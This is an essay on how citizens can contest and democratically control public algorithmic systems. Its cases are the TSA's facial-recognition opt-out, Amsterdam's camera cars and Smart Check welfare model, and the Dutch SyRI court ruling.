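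Under TSA policy, travellers can decline the photograph and have an officer check their identity instead. The agency promises that this takes no longer and that travellers keep their place in line. As written, the opt-out meets all the conditions except that people must know about it. The TSA relies mainly on signs to tell them, and Engadget's *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* warns that these can be small, badly placed or missing.

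In *Comply to Fly?*, Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025) analysed 420 responses from travellers for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harms from AI. The responses covered trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and early June 2025. Only four respondents (1%) said an officer had asked for their consent. More than half (56%) saw no sign about opting out, and 74% received no clear information about the programme.

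Of the 237 travellers who asked to opt out, 195 (82%) succeeded, 29 failed and 13 weren't sure. Another 174 did not ask, for the following reasons:

| Why they did not ask | Travellers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know they could | 83 | 48% |
| The scan happened before they had a chance | 48 | 28% |
| Felt uncomfortable or feared the consequences | 35 | 20% |
| Simply did not ask | 8 | 5% |

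For 166 of these 174 people, accepting the scan was no evidence that they agreed to it, so the TSA would learn little from counting how many passengers opt out.

The survey can't show how common these experiences are among all travellers, because people chose to respond to a campaign that was also telling them about their right to opt out. They were probably more likely than other passengers to know about this right, so the survey may well understate how many people don't. It probably overstates how often officers treat travellers badly, since people who have had a bad experience have more reason to report it.

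Of the 192 respondents who described how officers had treated them, 130 (67%) reported negative treatment. Engadget presents the 67% as a share of all travellers surveyed, but 130 is only 31% of the 420 surveyed. Some of the reports are still serious. Twenty-seven people said officers had set them aside for extra manual screening after they opted out, and 23 said officers had given them false information, such as that the scan was mandatory or that refusing would put them on a list.

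Two travellers opted out of being photographed at the Las Vegas airport in March 2025. Both had the right to do so, but how easy it was depended on the officer they met. One officer replied, "That's fine, you just have to tell me," checked the traveller's licence and let them through. Another closed her lane, left the traveller waiting for five minutes, spent five more on the documents and then suggested allowing the photograph next time.

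### What official reviews found

In May 2025, staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, published a review of the programme and recommended that it stay voluntary. According to Buolamwini and colleagues' summary of the review's figures, the software wrongly failed to match 0.21% of West African travellers, about 9% more often than the average for all groups. The rate at which it matched a face to someone else's varied more, and was 5.36 times as high for West African women aged 65 and over as for Central American males aged 12 to 20. An honest traveller is more likely to notice a failure to match, because it can mean delay and extra screening, while a false match at this kind of checkpoint may let an impostor through.

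The TSA identified only 97 complaints about face scans between May 2023 and February 2024, although it receives about 2,000 reports of all kinds a day. The complaint system had no category for facial recognition, which left people no obvious way to report a problem with it, so the board's staff did not take the low number as a sign that travellers were content.

In November 2024, twelve senators wrote to the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, about the programme. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2025) announced an audit two months later. According to Biometric Update, the public summary, dated 15 September 2026, found that the machines normally deleted passengers' information promptly, but that a vendor doing repairs or upgrades could extract images of licences and passports without the TSA's knowledge. The agency had no clear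 policy on this access, did not track it, could not verify that the vendor deleted the images properly, and did not tell passengers that their data might have been stored. The summary doesn't give the number of people affected or report any misuse.

In *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data*, Cope and Ladun (2026) see "massive privacy implications" for passengers who don't opt out. Those who do opt out may not have been protected either, because the vendor could extract images of identity documents, and passengers who refuse the camera may still have to put their licence in the machine. Four of the survey's respondents complained about this. The TSA should therefore tell passengers which of their data still enters the system when they opt out.

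### From the Blueprint to the 2025 memorandum

The Blueprint, which now survives only on an archived website, created no enforceable right. In March 2024, the White House's Office of Management and Budget turned part of it into a requirement for federal agencies. Under memorandum M-24-10, agencies using AI that affects people's rights had to give people a convenient and prominent way to choose a human alternative, where practicable. The White House used airport face scans as an example when it announced the memorandum.

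The exceptions were wide. Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI they used solely to deal with fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct criminal investigations. They could also waive the requirement if the human alternative would be less fair or if an opt-out would cause them undue hardship.

In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which dropped the opt-out requirement from the minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Agencies still have to test such systems, assess their effects, train the people who oversee them and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. As under the new British law, people now have to rely more on objecting after a decision is made, and most people never object.

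Travellers can still refuse a face scan, but mainly because the TSA's own policy allows it. DHS had a directive on facial recognition, but removed it from its website in February 2025 without clarifying whether it still applied. The programme is growing, and the TSA has requested $41 million for the machines in fiscal year 2027, which the agency says would bring full deployment forward from 2042 to 2029.

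The Traveler Privacy Protection Act, a bill senators introduced in 2025, would reverse the default, so that officers check documents by hand unless a traveller chooses the scan. This would help most of the 83 people who did not know they could refuse, because they would have had a manual check without asking for one. The agency would also have to inform travellers about the scan and persuade them that it is worth having.

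### The cost of a second procedure

A human alternative to automated decisions can look wasteful if few people use it. Suppose a city keeps six officials to decide cases by hand, at a cost of €300,000 a year. If 3,000 people opt out, each case costs €100. If only 300 do, each costs €1,000, and the city will be tempted to dismiss the officials.

But the city already needs people who can decide cases, because someone has to take over when the software fails and review objections. The Blueprint recommends keeping this human fallback for as long as the system is in use. If the same officials also handle opt-outs, the city only has to pay for the additional work. That may still be too expensive for millions of small parking fines. It is easier to justify for decisions that can take away someone's home or income, and there are fewer of those.

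### Faster service for people who accept

The TSA also runs separate face-scan lanes for members of PreCheck, its paid programme for vetted travellers. The Points Guy's *TSA PreCheck Touchless ID is now live at more than 60 airports* (2026) recommends them for skipping the normal PreCheck line without taking out an ID. These lanes are opt-in, and The Spokesman-Review's *TSA's faster PreCheck lane is expanding to more airports* notes that travellers can return to the standard check at any time.

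Passengers who stay out of these lanes are not punished, but they may wait longer than those who sign up. The TSA could defend this difference as a benefit of the technology, which is fair as long as the ordinary line moves as fast as it did before. The defence fails if the agency takes officers from the ordinary line to staff the new lanes, because travellers who refuse then wait longer so that others can wait less. The TSA would have to publish waiting times for both lines to show which is happening.

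Whether people are free to opt out also depends on what they would lose by waiting. A passenger can usually spare five minutes, but a claimant whose rent is due on Friday can't really choose to wait six weeks for an official's decision when software could give one today.

### The people who stay in the system

An opt-out protects the person who uses it but leaves the system unchanged for everyone else. Even that protection is sometimes incomplete. Ten respondents to the airport survey said that cameras pointed at the queue, so their faces could appear in other travellers' photographs.

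Opt-outs can help improve a system if the operator studies them. The Blueprint recommends publishing figures on who chooses the human alternative and how long they wait. If older women refused a face scan unusually often, the agency would have a reason to ask them why and to check the scan's error rates. But refusals would only be a prompt to investigate, because the people worst affected may be the least likely to know they can refuse.

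### Enforcement systems

Opt-outs work worst where people have something to hide. Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* says that DHS lets people opt out of facial recognition without penalty only when it isn't used for enforcement. The reason for this limit is that guilty suspects would opt out if they could.

In some cases, people could opt out of the software and still be subject to enforcement. Amsterdam could let residents refuse a score from its holiday-rental model and have an official decide from the neighbour's report whether to inspect. But a resident's refusal would itself become a clue that they are letting illegally. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that neighbours report 1,000 residents, of whom 100 are letting illegally. Half of the offenders opt out because they hope an official will be easier to fool, and 5% of the innocent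 residents opt out because they dislike being scored. The group that opts out then contains 50 offenders and 45 innocent people, so about 53% of it is guilty, compared with about 5.5% of those who did not opt out.

An official who knew these figures would want to inspect everyone who had refused. The city could hide refusals from officials or forbid officials to consider them, but innocent residents would have to trust that it had done so. Many would sensibly accept the score to avoid attracting attention. A rule that bars the city from using birth dates or family composition would protect them better, because it would apply to every resident without anyone having to ask for it.

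## Public control over whether and how a system is used

Overrides, objections and opt-outs deal with one person's case at a time. They don't change the council's rules, the executive's decision to use a model or the developers' choice of data, all of which still apply to the next resident.

Public control lets citizens have a say before an operator builds or buys a system, scrutinise it while it runs, and get it changed or stopped through politicians or the courts. A right to object doesn't seem to replace public control for the people most affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their fundamental rejection of it.

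### Five loops between citizens and a camera car

*Contestable Camera Cars* presents a Five Loops model of how citizens can influence a public AI system. It starts from ordinary representative democracy. Citizens elect a council, the council and the executive make policy, developers turn the policy into software, and the software and officials make decisions about citizens. Five loops run in the opposite direction, from citizens or their objections back to an earlier stage. For Amsterdam's parking cars, they could work like this (the changes in the last column are invented):

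| Loop | What enters it | Who acts | What could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Appeals | One driver's reasons and evidence | An official who reviews the fine | That driver's fine |
| 2. Participation in development | Residents' and couriers' knowledge of how people use the street | Developers | The software, which now takes an extra photograph to show whether a van is unloading |
| 3. Participation in policy-making | Arguments about what the cars are for | Council and executive | The purpose, if the city stops using the cars to look for stolen vehicles |
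| 4. From appeals to development | The record of all objections and their results | Developers | The software, which no longer confuses two letters on number plates |
| 5. From appeals to policy | The same record | Council and executive | The rules, which now give drivers ten minutes to pay |

Most research on contestability concerns individual appeals or participation early in a system's development, so the last three rows have received much less attention. Drivers can contribute to the last two loops without attending a meeting or knowing one another, because the loops use their objections as input. But reports of each fault have to reach the people with the authority to correct it. Developers can fix software that misreads number plates, but a complaint that a five-minute limit is too short for a parent carrying a baby has to reach the city, because the software is applying the city's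 policy correctly.

A change of policy doesn't automatically update the software that enforces it. Amsterdam civil servants told researchers that the city has no routine for updating its business rules and code after a new government changes policy. A system can therefore keep enforcing a policy that voters have rejected.

### Finding a shared fault in many objections

Suppose a city issues 100,000 parking fines a year. Drivers object to 5,000 of them, and 1,500 objections (30%) succeed. On one shopping street, drivers object to 200 of 2,000 fines, and 150 objections (75%) succeed. Objections therefore overturn 7.5% of the fines on this street, compared with 1.5% in the whole city. If 120 of the 150 drivers who won were unloading goods, the inspectors are probably failing to recognise loading vans in the photographs. A reviewer who sees only a few of these cases a month may never notice the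 pattern.

The same fault could go unnoticed on a poorer street. Suppose the city issues another 2,000 fines there and just as many are wrong, but drivers object only a tenth as often. If 15 of their 20 objections succeed, 0.75% of the fines are overturned, which is half the city average. A city that ranked its streets by the number of successful objections would overlook this one.

The success rate is a better warning sign, because it is 75% on both streets. It can mislead too, since people who rarely object may do so only when they have a very strong case. The city should therefore use objections to find suspicious streets, then have inspectors recheck a random sample of the fines that nobody disputed.

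### What 17 civil servants saw in the way

Researchers developed the Five Loops model from interviews about a film. The film, which they made with a filmmaker, is an animated collage just under two minutes long about a camera car that detects rubbish in the street, an idea Amsterdam had tried in a pilot. In the film, some people feel watched and avoid public places, the software mistakes people's belongings for rubbish, and real rubbish piles up because the model is outdated. Citizens read an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with a representative and agree on what to do. The city then states the car's purpose on its side, deletes personal data before sending the images, has a person check them and retrains the model.

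Between May and September 2022, the researchers showed the film to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI and interviewed each one, usually for 30 to 45 minutes. They identified 13 challenges in the answers and grouped them under three themes: citizens' participation, democratic control and the city's capacity.

Several civil servants doubted that citizens knew enough to contest a system effectively. Some residents and civic groups, for example, wrongly believed that the parking cars recorded images of people. But city staff could misunderstand a system too. One interviewee described a model that scored 0.8 for how well the areas it marked overlapped with the real objects. Colleagues called this 80% accuracy, which is a different measure.

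They also worried about "reporting inequality". Affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often and so get better service. The rubbish-detecting car was partly meant to correct this, but if the city adjusted the system whenever someone complained, affluent neighbourhoods could regain their advantage.

The interviewees said that members of the city's executive, who answer to citizens, commission AI projects but often know too little about them to debate them properly with the council. Developers know more but do not answer to citizens, especially if they work for an outside company. Many of the city's oversight bodies also respond only to incidents and can't investigate a system on their own initiative.

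Some obstacles were practical. Supplier contracts typically last three years, and the city may have to wait for the next one before it can demand more transparency. Moving a successful pilot into daily use can take three to five years. The software that passes fault reports to developers accepted them from officials but not directly from citizens, so citizens had no proper way to enter loop 4. One interviewee expected staff shortages like those in freedom-of-information work, where the handling of requests was two years behind.

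These details are the most useful part of the study, because another city can check whether its contracts and software have the same faults. The interviews can't show how often each obstacle prevents a change, or whether a city that removed them would treat people better. Ten of the 17 interviewees worked in innovation and research, mainly on pilots, and all 17 were reacting to a film they had just seen. The researchers interviewed no citizens. Amsterdam develops some of its AI itself, so a city that buys everything from suppliers probably has more basic problems.

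### Ten redesigns of the holiday-rental model

Alfrink and his colleagues also tested whether professional designers could use these ideas. They held five workshops at Dutch design agencies, with 18 participants in all. Each workshop began with an introduction to contestable AI and a large infographic showing how citizens can influence a system. The participants then spent 33 to 55 minutes sketching ways to make Amsterdam's holiday-rental model more contestable, and presented their ideas to one another. They produced ten concepts.

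The researchers identified nine main mechanisms in these concepts and traced each to one of three metaphors for public AI. Four came from the *arena* metaphor, in which AI is a place where people can fight out their disagreements productively: controls for correcting an output, requests for human intervention, penalties that vary with a person's circumstances, and ways of dealing with bias in neighbours' reports. Three came from the *black box* metaphor, in which AI is an opaque machine that somebody needs to explain: explanations, notifications and tools for public scrutiny.

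The last two treated it as a *sovereign*, a benevolent ruler that people entrust with coordinating society. In one, the city would send all residents an annual assessment with the data it held on them, a provisional risk score and the political parties' opinions of the current policy. The researchers had asked the designers to make a risk model easier to dispute, but this proposal would also score every resident every year. In the other, the city would use the system to reward considerate landlords.

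The concepts also focused on the person facing a fine. Although the infographic showed all the loops, only two of the ten concepts even partly included monitoring objections for patterns. Two partly included participation in policy-making, and three gave citizens some role in developing the system.

This doesn't prove that designers neglect politics, because with less than an hour to redesign an existing system, a web page is easier to sketch than a new procedure for the city council. The workshops also had no comparison group without the infographic, so they can't show whether the arena metaphor influenced anyone. Alfrink, who favours contestability, ran the workshops and did most of the analysis. He describes the other two metaphors as the researchers' best assumptions about what the designers had in mind. The study is useful as a warning that people can add explanations, notices and dashboards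 to a system in good faith without changing who holds power.

### The judgment against SyRI

A court stopped the Dutch system SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, "system risk indication") outright. SyRI was a national system for detecting benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Municipalities and national agencies could have it link their records, such as those on work, housing, debts and benefits. A secret risk model then picked out people who might be worth investigating, and the law did not require anyone to tell them they had been picked out.

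On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But the intrusion on private life has to be in fair balance with that aim, and the court could not check this because the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators. It found the legislation insufficiently transparent and verifiable. It also saw a risk of discrimination, since the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

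People could hardly have achieved this by objecting to individual decisions, because most did not know that SyRI had flagged them, and a risk report was not a formal decision they could object to. A group of civil-society organisations sued the state over the legislation itself, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The state did not appeal, and SyRI ended for everyone, including people who had never heard of it.

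However, the judgment left the government free to pursue the same purpose in another way. In 2024, parliament passed a broader law, which critics call "Super SyRI", on data sharing between public authorities and private partners. A court can rule that a system breaks the law, but it doesn't decide whether the state should profile people for fraud.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ended its welfare screening system, Smart Check, without court involvement. The system scored applications to decide which ones needed investigation, a choice that caseworkers had previously made. Investigators can demand bank records and make unannounced home visits, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city began designing the system in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more of the faulty applications.

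The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes a model that Amsterdam trained on 3,400 past welfare investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city used a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to a score.

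Before using Smart Check on anyone, the city tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
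| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those whose application needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last shows that flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations.

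No adjustment could have satisfied all four measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups have 1,000 applicants each, with 100 faulty applications in the first group and 200 in the second. A model finds half of the faulty applications in each group and wrongly flags 50 people in each, so the burden on the groups is equal. But 50 of the 100 people flagged in the first group are flagged wrongly, compared with 50 of the 150 flagged in the second. Choosing between these measures means deciding which kind of unfairness matters more, which is a political question.

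The city then reweighted the training data so that faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities counted for less and their sound applications for more, and it did the reverse for Western nationalities. In the next test, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared. The city did not try to correct other differences, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

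Smart Check did much worse in the live pilot in 2023, when it screened nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding the right ones. Its bias also reversed. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports finds the reversal harder to explain than the extra flags. The city had probably set the threshold for flagging too low, because over half of the applications in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%.

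Amsterdam had also heard objections from people the system would affect. Its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, first learned of the plan in autumn 2021. After the council commented, the city used fewer variables and dropped age. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the experiment.

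### Who stopped Smart Check

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city's executive responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias, and that council parties would rightly have criticised him.

Groot Wassink's decision to stop Smart Check depended on the city having measured bias and performance in the pilot and being prepared to act on the results. It also depended on his having to defend himself before politicians who could see those results. The Participation Council had influenced the design but had no power to stop the project. Had the pilot gone well, the city would probably have kept Smart Check without answering the committee's objection on principle.

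According to the Pulitzer Center, the city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had set for its start. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, thought the executive was informing the council rather than asking it to decide. She also thought the council had never settled what kind of profiling was justified, so that question remained open for the next system after the pilot ended.

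Stopping Smart Check did not make the welfare office fair. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, although its own tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in that procedure. Public control should therefore cover the old procedure as well as the software. During the pilot, Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. A better pilot would have sent a random share of applications to caseworkers for the usual screening.

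Amsterdam did not adopt its model for detecting illegal holiday rentals, partly because of pandemic delays and partly because new legislation removed much of the need for it. Hosts now had to have a permit and a registration number, so the city could look for illegal rentals on rental websites without relying on neighbours' reports or scoring residents.

### Registers of algorithms

Citizens can't demand changes to a system they have never heard of. Public registers list the algorithms that authorities use and describe each one's purpose, data and safeguards. Amsterdam has its own register, and the Netherlands has a national one.

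A register can mislead residents if its entries are incomplete. *Researchworthiness*, an automatically translated entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, lists the system as "Out of use". The entry was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the city stopped the pilot, but it still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing procedure on almost all sensitive characteristics and assesses applications better than staff do. It omits the pilot's results, the Participation Council's objection and the reason the system ended. A resident who relied on it would think the city had given up a successful system.

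Journalists learned far more by requesting the documents. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports the code and several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests and sent back the totals. This took time and trust, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results. But this arrangement is a practical way for outsiders to examine a system without seeing personal data. The SyRI court had nothing comparable. A register would be much more useful if each entry included regular test results and operators had to record why they stopped using a system.

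### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, public bodies must assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most systems that the Act lists as high-risk. They must describe how and for how long they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect and what harm it could do. They must also explain how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They send the results to a regulator and normally publish a summary in an EU database. The Act's requirements for these systems, including this one, are now due to apply from December 2027.

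The assessment forces an operator to think about harm while it can still change its plans. But the Act does not require the operator to get the regulator's approval or to consult the people affected, though its preamble encourages consultation. An operator can therefore list serious risks, describe some countermeasures and still use the system.

Smart Check suggests that better paperwork might not be enough. According to the Algorithm Register, the city carried out a data protection assessment, an AI impact assessment and a human rights assessment. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The bias in the pilot still surprised the city, because an assessment made in advance is only a prediction of how a system will perform. An operator should therefore state in the assessment which results would make it stop using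 the system, then publish the results. For Smart Check, the city could have promised to stop if the model wrongly flagged one group 10% more often than another.

### Citizen panels

Impact assessments mostly record what officials and experts think. Citizen panels gather the public's views, usually by inviting randomly selected residents. In deliberative polling, a large sample answers a survey, discusses balanced information, questions experts and then answers the survey again. A mini-public is a smaller group that hears evidence and makes recommendations. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich combines both methods with technology assessment in its research on AI in cities. IEAI (2025) presents a method based on a participatory process in Amsterdam.

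Panels can handle difficult questions if they have enough time. In 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each, in Coventry and Manchester, spent five days considering whether AI should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. They generally preferred accuracy in medical cases, but wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. A public body could use this distinction in its policy, whereas a survey asking whether people want AI to be transparent would probably have shown only that they do.

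Random selection works badly when a system affects a small group. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, roughly 4% of its population. A random panel of 18 residents would on average include fewer than one of them. For a system like Smart Check, the city also needs a body like the Participation Council, because its members know what an investigation is like. *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (2022) adds that participation should help publics form, not just consult existing ones. This matters for people who share a risk score, since most of them don't know about each other.

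### Stars for democratic control

Herman Veluwenkamp, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, is developing a way to rate how much democratic control people have over a system. Vos describes a scale from one to five stars in *Autonomous systems should be fairer and more democratic*. An operator can earn a higher rating by allowing objections, revealing the values behind a system and organising citizen panels.

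Veluwenkamp uses smart traffic lights as his test case. Such lights may determine whether cyclists go first in heavy rain, or whether lorries carrying sugar beet get priority during the harvest. He says citizens find it hard to learn how the lights set these priorities or to object to them, and that no politician can be held to account. Traffic lights are a good example because nobody can opt out of them and nobody receives a decision they can appeal. Political parties could also reasonably disagree about who should wait.

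A rating would let a council compare systems quickly and could embarrass the operators of the worst ones. But operators could collect stars for procedures that change nothing. Smart Check would have done fairly well on all three criteria, since applicants could object to a refusal, the city had published its aims and fairness tests, and an advisory committee had met three times, yet the committee's advice to stop had no effect. The scale should therefore also cover who can stop the system and whether the operator has ever changed anything in response to the public. If nobody can stop the system and the operator has never made such a change, it should get at most two stars.

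### Participation for show

Critics of participation can point to the Participation Council, which got age removed from a model that it did not want at all. An operator that accepts small changes can make it look as if the people affected approved the project. Some Amsterdam civil servants also thought that government should take responsibility and not hide behind participatory processes. Residents seem to share these doubts, since a city survey found that few believed they had any real influence.

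This is a good argument against advice that officials can ignore, but not against participation in general. The city could have asked the committee in 2019, before spending years on the model, whether to build one at all. It could also have been required to answer the 2022 letter in writing and put the dispute to a city council vote. Green's proposal that an elected body must approve an agency's justification would have had a similar effect. The council might still have approved Smart Check, but its members would have had to defend that choice to voters.

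### Unequal voices

People with technical or legal knowledge and free evenings tend to dominate consultations. The civil servants spoke of the "usual suspects" and said that low literacy made it harder for some residents to contribute. A software engineer who is interested in the camera cars may therefore have more influence than a courier who is fined every week.

The city sometimes pays participants, and it has gone to festivals and community centres to meet people. Random selection and an independent adviser who works for the participants also help. None of this makes influence equal, so a public body should check what it hears against evidence that doesn't depend on who speaks up, such as the random sample of undisputed parking fines. Not consulting the public rarely makes influence more equal, because it leaves all of it to suppliers and senior officials.

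### Majorities and minorities

Public control can also make things worse for people whom the majority distrusts. If every welfare recipient in Amsterdam voted against Smart Check, the other 96% of residents could outvote them. A council might win votes by investigating recipients more. The elected Dutch parliament passed the legislation behind SyRI.

Courts exist partly to protect minorities from systems that a majority supports. The judges in The Hague assessed SyRI without regard to its popularity, and a human right that depended on majority support would protect hardly anyone who needed it. But a lawsuit takes years and needs an organisation that can pay for it, and many bad systems are legal. A group like the Participation Council could therefore have the power to suspend a system until the city council has debated the group's objections in public and voted. Unlike a veto, this would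 not let 15 unelected people decide for the whole city, but it would require the majority to hear the minority before overruling it.

### Delay

Debates, panels and votes take time, and the delay can hurt people whom a system would help. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. If the city built one, each month of consultation beforehand would cost those people a month's benefit.

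Delaying a system for a council debate is much easier to justify when the system can take money away from people. Amsterdam worked on Smart Check for about four years and spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. A council debate at the start would have added perhaps a few weeks, and could have saved most of the money if the council had rejected the system. A camera that finds rubbish needs less debate than a model used to send investigators to people's homes, so a city can reserve the full procedure for systems that threaten someone's income, home or liberty. Developers can keep working during the debate by testing a model on past applications, as Amsterdam did, without consequences for the applicants. They can then give the council the results before it votes.
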